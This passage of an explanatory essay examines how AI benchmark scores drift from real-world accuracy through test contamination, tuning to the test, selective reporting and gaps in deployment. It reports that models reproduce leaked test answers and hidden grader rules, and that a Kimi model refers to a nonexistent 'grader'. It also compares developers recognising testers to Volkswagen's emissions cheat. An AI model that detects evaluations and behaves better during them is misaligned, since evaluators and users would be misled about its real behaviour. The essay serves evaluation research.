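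Three developers saw the same published scores, and only one, Google, clearly reduced guessing. Its improvement may have had other causes, such as its own research, complaints from business customers or the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which came out before the benchmark. Every developer saw the scores, so there is no comparison group. The scores also don't show whether a model that abstains more on AA-Omniscience does the same for ordinary users, who seldom tell it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

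Penalised scoring has spread. By March 2026 Artificial Analysis had included the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as giving a net score with the same penalty of 1. Developers have begun to see the measure in places they care about, but that doesn't prove they train their models for it.

Developers have their own reasons to reduce hallucination, and some did so before AA-Omniscience existed. Anthropic had no such ranking to aim for when it built Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate when the benchmark launched. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The company had also promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block a launch after it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Companies that buy AI for legal or medical work want fewer invented facts, and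 developers may fear lawsuits or bad publicity.

OpenAI's later results suggest that these reasons don't always outweigh the rewards for answering. Users notice when a chatbot says it doesn't know, but they miss many wrong answers, so a developer that makes its model more cautious will annoy people at once and get little credit for the errors it prevents. A published penalty for wrong answers gives the developer some of that credit, provided buyers look at the net score as well as the accuracy.

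## How scores rise without accuracy rising

A benchmark rewards accuracy only if developers have no easier way to get a better score. They have three main alternatives:

- **Contamination** is the presence of a benchmark's own test items or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident.
- **Tuning to the test**, often called benchmaxxing, means optimising a model for a benchmark's format and type of task without training on the test items.
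- **Selective reporting** means testing several versions or set-ups and publishing only the best result.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. They can try to filter these out, but Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people soon copy new benchmarks into forums, code repositories and other datasets, where a filter may miss them. In an early demonstration of the problem, researchers in 2024 wrote GSM1k, a set of new questions resembling the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and found that some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

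Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It gets that 20% right, plus 60% of the other 80%, for a score of 68%. A model that can answer 90% unaided would rise only to 92% if it had memorised the same share. In general, a model that can answer a share *a* of the questions unaided and has memorised a share *c* of the answers scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. Memorising the same share of answers therefore raises a weak model's score more than a strong model's and narrows the gap between them.

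In practice, a model remembers only some of what it has seen. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a model's score rises when it has seen a test's answers in training. The test used new four-option programming tasks whose correct answers could be found only in a private list, so a model that hadn't seen the list would score about 25%. For each combination of two models and two programming languages, Singh trained two variants of the model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks. A variant that had seen a task's answer was right 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points more often than the variant that hadn't, depending on the model and the language. The gain was about as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tables or functions in them changed too. The sizes of these gains depend on how Singh trained the models, but the experiment shows that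 rewording a leaked benchmark doesn't remove the advantage of having seen its answers.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of contamination in some recent models. They tested four Chinese base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, often in the original order and with the right answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming exercise.

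The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. The table shows the share of questions leaked on five of the benchmarks, followed by the averages for all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
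|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

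ERNIE drops from first place to last. But marking leaked questions wrong is harsh, because a model could have answered many of them without the leak. The published scores make it possible to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on leaked questions and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% |
| MMLU | 92% | 87% |
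| GPQA | 76% | 50% |

If the leaked questions were left out instead of marked wrong, ERNIE would average about 84 and still come first. That figure is probably too high, because the method finds only the questions that a model happens to write out. A model that reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA has very likely seen the other 15% too. Without contamination, ERNIE's average would almost certainly be between 69 and 84, too wide a range to tell where it would rank.

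GPQA gives the clearest sign that the leak helped. ERNIE scored 59% overall, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51%. On the questions it didn't reproduce, ERNIE scored 50%, about the same as the others.

DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points from its average. About a third of that loss came from WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model given one sentence can produce the other without having been trained on the test. So a base model can score well with few signs of leakage, although finding no leaks doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

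Test content can also enter a model during later training, when a developer teaches it to carry out tasks. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't mention vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. During ordinary work, its output included hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

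An AI judge counted these cases, and a model might guess some rules, such as the usual range of a soprano. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, whose work Qin and colleagues were repeating, found that the newer Kimi model kept following a hidden rule even when a task's instructions contradicted it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI dropped

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in 2024. The company had asked experts to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each problem, and kept those without obvious faults. Scores on the set became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

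Engineers re-examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set. A model that had never seen the original repairs might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

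OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check whether they had seen the problems in training. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID.

Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty, because a model trained on the original repair can meet requirements that the instructions leave out. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. Knowing a program's history is useful in real work too, but here it could determine whether a sound repair passed.

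OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems. The best models' score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

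Models must have passed many of these broken problems. On the lower count, 27.4% of problems were broken, so the sound ones could contribute at most 72.6 points to a score of 80.3%, and at least 7.7 points came from broken ones. The same review found that only 4.1% of the benchmark's problems had tests weak enough to pass an incomplete repair, so at least 3.6 points came from problems with misleading instructions or unstated requirements. A model could have met such requirements by luck, by working them out from the surrounding code or by remembering the original repair. Memory may be the least important, because OpenAI's earlier probes had found far fewer signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

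Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The operator would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. Operators should probably repeat the audits too, since the faults in SWE-bench Verified survived a review by three experts per problem.

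### Tuning to the test

A developer can keep test questions out of the training data and still write thousands of similar ones, drill the model in the benchmark's answer format, or work out what the grader rewards. Some of this is good training, because practising for a test that resembles users' work helps them too. This tuning misleads buyers when the gain disappears on slightly different tasks, so researchers check for this by changing the tasks.

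MaxxBench, created by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in 2026, is built from 89 problems in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. MaxxBench changes the problems' requirements or starting code, for instance by asking for lowercase filenames, and adjusts the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original problems to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

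Part of each drop may have occurred because changing a problem can make it harder for any model, whether or not it was tuned for DeepSWE. The comparison doesn't include a model that had certainly not been tuned, which would show how large that part is. The two drops are nearly equal. Kimi's lead shrinks from 8 points to 5.5, a change well within the noise on 89 problems. The comparison suggests that the original scores overstate how well both models handle unfamiliar coding work, but it doesn't show that either gained an unfair lead over the other.

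Uneven results across fields are another possible sign of tuning. Kimi K3 matched leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on coding benchmarks, but it performed only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all the biology benchmarks in LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. The gap alone proves little, because a developer may legitimately specialise in coding. But LatchBio also read many of the model's 2,544 test runs and found that it often mentioned a "grader", even when there wasn't one. This would make sense if its training had included a great many graded tests.

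*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effect of tuning a model for Chatbot Arena, the best-known site where users vote on answers. The researchers trained three versions of one model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the site. They compared each version with a model from Meta on 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The training improved performance on Arena prompts but on nothing else the researchers measured.

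LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain on the live site, because it used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI model, not human voters, judged the answers. The objection is fair as far as the size of the effect is concerned. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the site's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so one month's prompts are of some use in preparing for the next month's. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

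### Publishing the best of many results

Every measured score contains some luck, so a developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score tends to publish a lucky one. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model. Each copy has only about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true quality, but the chance that at least one copy does so is nearly 50%. The best of the 27 scores is on average about two standard errors too high.

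| Equally good entries tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

For evenly matched contests, the standard error of an arena score is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 8 points after 2,000 votes. The highest score among 27 identical entries would then be about 16 points too high.

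In the month before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, Chatbot Arena hosted 27 private versions that Singh and colleagues traced to the company. The site let developers test unreleased models under false names and didn't require them to publish every result. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so testing could also help it find one that voters preferred. But users didn't necessarily get the version that had earned the ranking. Meta's ranked entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released.

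To measure how much luck alone affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing only the higher score. LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, pointing out that the simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena itself estimated the bias at about 11 points after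 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new users vote, because their votes aren't selected for good luck. If a model's first 2,000 votes overrate it by 16 points, 2,000 new ones cut the excess to about 8, and 18,000 new ones cut it to less than 2. Luck can help a developer most in the first days after a launch, when the press and buyers are most interested.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and thought that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site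 had room for.

After the criticism, LMArena said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and would mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena would also label the new model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted much more. They asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and strictly limit the number of private versions, such as to three at a time. Under LMArena's rule, a developer that tests exactly ten identical versions can still gain about 12 points by luck without a "provisional" label. With three versions, the expected gain would be about 7 points.

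Developers can also choose among test set-ups. A coding agent's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it may make. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers publish very little of this information with their scores. Marie thought the reality was more complicated than the scores published by early September 2026, on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared to be better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Without details of the set-ups, buyers can't tell how much of such a gap comes from the models.

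### Checks that found little inflation

The simplest check on a developer's published score is to run the test again. The research group Epoch AI did this for eight models on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 very difficult science questions. It chose each developer's best model among those it had tested itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
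| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss a 4-point exaggeration by a single developer. Averaging all eight gives a more informative result: published scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, give or take about 2 points, so typical inflation of more than 3 points is unlikely. Leaving out Mistral, whose figure came from an outside evaluator, raises the average difference to 1.1 points.

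This is good evidence that leading developers don't invent their GPQA scores or get them from a specially favourable set-up, such as asking a question many times and submitting the most common answer. It can't rule out contamination or tuning, because Epoch used the same questions. A model that had memorised the answers would do just as well for Epoch as for its developer. It also doesn't show whether developers leave out other benchmarks on which their models did badly.

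Comparing models' scores on published and secret questions can reveal contamination. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its factual test that penalises wrong answers. The models' net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored higher on them.

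This result is only partly reassuring because the company made the comparison when it launched the new version. Models already on the market would have had no chance to learn any questions it had only just published. The close match does suggest that the two groups of questions are about equally difficult, so it is a useful baseline. If newer models do better on the public questions than on the others a year from now, contamination will be the likely reason.

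Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily verify results when the questions are secret. An organisation can instead keep replacing its questions, but this takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare models over time. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks as a model's internal calculations instead of as text, so that models could answer the questions but not learn from them. Making one such benchmark work for many different models is still a research problem.

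### When gaming changes the order

Contamination can raise every score on a leaderboard without changing the order. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first by their answers to the original questions and then by their answers to reworded versions. A model that had memorised the wording of a test should drop in the second ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

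The method can detect cheating. Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, one of these fell 17 places in the ranking when the wording changed, and another fell 10. In a simulation, they gave half the models an unfair advantage on half the questions, and the ranking changed noticeably only when the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. In 95% of real cases, the estimated advantage was 3.5 points or less.

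The LeakScale experiment suggests that both rankings could be contaminated, since a model can carry leaked answers over to reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng found that their main method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, so they repeated the comparison with newly written questions of the same kind, where remembering old answers would be little help. The correlation was still 0.972. The main limitation is that the models are old, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Their contamination seems to have been fairly even, whereas it was very uneven among the four newer base models that Qin and colleagues tested.

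The closer two models are in accuracy, the smaller the difference in gaming needed to reverse their order. Suppose model A can answer 85% of a test's questions unaided and has seen none of the answers, while model B can answer 80% unaided. By the earlier formula, B overtakes A if it has memorised more than a quarter of the answers. If A can answer only 81%, B needs to have memorised just over 5%. Small amounts of gaming can therefore change which of several closely matched models comes first while hardly affecting the ranking as a whole. A correlation across 47 models mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak models, but many buyers are choosing among the top few.

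The same goes for selective reporting. An extra 16 points on Chatbot Arena can move a good model past several others with similar scores, though it won't lift a poor model to the top. Tuning is likely to change the order when one developer does much more of it than the others, but the two MaxxBench results don't show this.

Even contamination that affects every model equally weakens the reward for accuracy. If all models have memorised half the answers, a developer that raises its model's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions it hasn't memorised gains only 2 points on the leaderboard. The gaps between models also halve, so chance more often determines which of two similar models ranks higher.

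Inflated scores can also mislead people about whether to check an AI's answers, even if the leaderboard ranks every model correctly. In the earlier inspection game example, the user should check whenever more than 2% of answers are wrong. If benchmark contamination makes a 3% error rate look like 1%, that user will stop checking too soon.

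## Why accuracy in tests differs from accuracy in use

Even when nobody games a benchmark, its scores may not match the accuracy users get. Measured accuracy is the share of correct answers under test conditions. Deployed accuracy is the share of correct answers, or of tasks done properly, when people use the product as sold. Outside checks protect users who don't check answers themselves only if measured accuracy is a good guide to deployed accuracy. The two can differ because users ask different questions, ask them less skilfully than a tester, need more from an answer than the grader requires, or get a different product from the one tested.

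### Other questions

A model's average score on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A is right on 95% of questions about common topics and 70% of those about rare ones, while model B is right on 90% and 85%. If common topics make up 90% of the benchmark's questions but only 50% of users' questions, model A scores higher on the benchmark (92.5% to 89.5%), but model B is more accurate in use (87.5% to 82.5%).

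| | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Model B | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Model A scores 3 points higher than the other model on the test but 5 points lower in use. It is the better choice only for people who ask about common topics more than three-quarters of the time. In use, it gives 17.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, and 15 of them are about rare topics, where users probably know least and are least likely to notice errors.

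If a tester publishes accuracy for each topic, buyers can recalculate the average with their own weights. A law firm could estimate those weights from its past questions. An outsider doing the same for the public would need to know what people ask, and developers hold most of those records.

How accurate an AI appears in a test depends on which questions the test includes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers took 60 cases written by clinicians, varied the details of each in 16 ways and recorded how urgently the service told the patient to seek care. It handled classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergency cases. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis,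 a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. A test made up only of strokes and severe allergic reactions would have missed these errors.

Another study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put questions about breathing problems to ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A buyer who wanted to know how often OpenAI's products underrate an emergency could find a figure of 8% or 52%, depending on the study. The studies also differed in the products they tested and how they marked the answers, so the different cases explain only part of the gap.

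Tests can also understate how accurate a model is in use. AA-Omniscience, for example, has deliberately hard questions and allows no web search. Someone who asks a chatbot easier questions with search switched on should get a much larger share of right answers than the model gets on the benchmark.

### Other users

A tester normally gives the model all the facts it needs in one clear message. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people have to supply them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

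The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two scenarios, asking them to imagine that the symptoms were their own. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

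| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and clearly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

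Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out necessary details in 16 of them. Only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions hardly better than they would have at random.

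Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A benchmark that uses one wording per question would record only one of those answers.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this experiment to break down the fall in accuracy from about 95% to 34%. Accuracy dropped to 83% when patients instead of doctors wrote the question, still in a single message, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. It dropped the last 30 points when users decided what to put in their answers. The sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which the steps are taken. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark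 could close only about half the gap, because the rest depends on what people do with the answer.

Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for human participants, but neither reliably predicted how well people would do with the models. They first gave the models medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios.

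But testing with real people need not be very expensive. Participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have added much more. Evaluators could repeat such an experiment for each major release, at least in a few fields where errors do serious harm.

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones might do better by asking users for information they leave out, as doctors routinely do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough for the doctor to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Most test cases don't require this work because their writers have already organized the patient's story.

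Recent models still seem weak at asking for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed medical cases to 11 models a little at a time and recorded what each model told the patient to do at every stage. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions meant to help. They often recommended a type of care before they had the facts to choose it.

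Users with more knowledge can get much more out of a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students had some idea of which symptoms mattered and which suggestions made sense. A chatbot's published score is therefore likely to be most misleading for people without training, who are also the least able to check its answers.

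### Other standards of success

A benchmark's grader may accept work that a user would reject. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had just stopped using. In a real project, even when a proposed repair passes the automatic tests, the maintainers, who look after the software, read it and decide whether to merge it into the program.

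METR recruited four maintainers of three software projects that appear in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only about 68% of those, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness.

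METR's figures imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of problems on average. The maintainers would have merged the repair for about 21% of problems, or 31% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected nearly half the repairs that the benchmark counted as correct.

Some of these rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A user might not care about that, although whoever maintains the program will. But the tests also missed errors of accuracy: some repairs broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem.

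METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some old human repairs. The result covers only three projects and relatively small repairs, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. It is still good evidence that a 60% score on this benchmark did not mean a model could finish 60% of such jobs unaided.

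Passing the tests doesn't make code secure either. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that found security holes in nearly 40% of programs from AI systems that scored well on coding tests.

Asking experts for their opinion instead of running automatic tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Raman and colleagues describe a study of health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for illnesses such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, and using the model led them to rethink their decisions. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The system would have passed an evaluation based on the workers' approval.

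### Another product

Benchmarks usually test a model, but people use a product built around it, with hidden instructions, search tools and a limit on how much computation each answer gets. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical services that run the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. Their answers about a drug interaction will differ, and a test of the model alone can't show which answer a patient will get.

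A buyer also cannot assume that a feature that works with one model will work with another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same extra instructions to help users check their answers. One model's rating for this rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. The researchers also examined 16 benchmarks and found that none gave developers credit for models that help users check answers, for example by pointing out uncertain claims or citing sources.

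Companies that run the same model can deliver different versions of it. Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to run, and many companies sell access to them. A company can save money by storing the model's internal numbers less precisely, which may change its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared answers from such companies with answers from the original model. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers did not match what the original would produce.

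A mismatch means that the published scores belong to a different system. The system in use may be no less accurate, since a company might have changed only the style or length of the answers. Outsiders can do this kind of audit only when they have the original model to compare with. If the developer keeps the model private, they can check only whether its behavior has changed since they last looked.

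Developers can also miss faults in how a model is served. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that in August 2025 it sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported.

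A benchmark can miss such a fault because the effect on overall accuracy is small. If the misdirected requests had been right 10 percentage points less often than usual, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points, even in the worst hour. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 1 point, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Users whose requests kept going to the wrong servers would have seen a much larger drop.

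Updates can also make a product's accuracy in use differ from its test results, because a test measures only the version available that day. An evaluator who tested ChatGPT once a month would probably have missed OpenAI's short-lived update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### A seller that recognises the test

These differences can arise without any intention to deceive, but a seller can also deliberately give the tester a better product than the customer, as Volkswagen did in its diesel emissions scandal. American regulators tested new diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen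 oxides, according to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators could not have found the Volkswagens' excess emissions by repeating the official test. The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit could be met in normal driving. Drivers could not have found the fault because they can't see or smell how much nitrogen oxide a car gives off. They also had little reason to look, since most of the harm fell on other people.

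An AI developer could recognise a tester more easily than a car can detect an emissions test. The tester may use an account in its own name, ask questions from a published benchmark or send thousands of questions in a row. The developer could then spend more computation on those answers. A developer can also submit a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena. Models may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, as Kimi K3's references to a nonexistent "grader" suggest.

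To test accuracy in use, a tester can act as an ordinary customer by opening normal accounts, writing new questions the way users write them, and spreading them over days or weeks. The developer then cannot easily tell the tester from the public, and the tester gets the same instructions, tools, routing and updates as everybody else.

### Measuring products in use

The largest tests of this kind have been about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a test that the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists marked 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

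They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Poor sourcing, such as a citation that didn't support the claim, was the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

The 20% figure is more useful for a reader who never opens the sources. The better-known 45% figure includes answers that were correct but badly sourced. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant had them in more than 24%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

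The results also varied with the question, as in the example of models A and B. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions where fact and opinion are hard to separate.

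Some features of the study could exaggerate the problem. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would add and which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The broadcasters' own journalists marked the answers, and broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for readers. But the journalists knew the subjects well and could compare each answer with the original report, which most users never do.

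*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. Newer evidence comes from smaller or narrower studies. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

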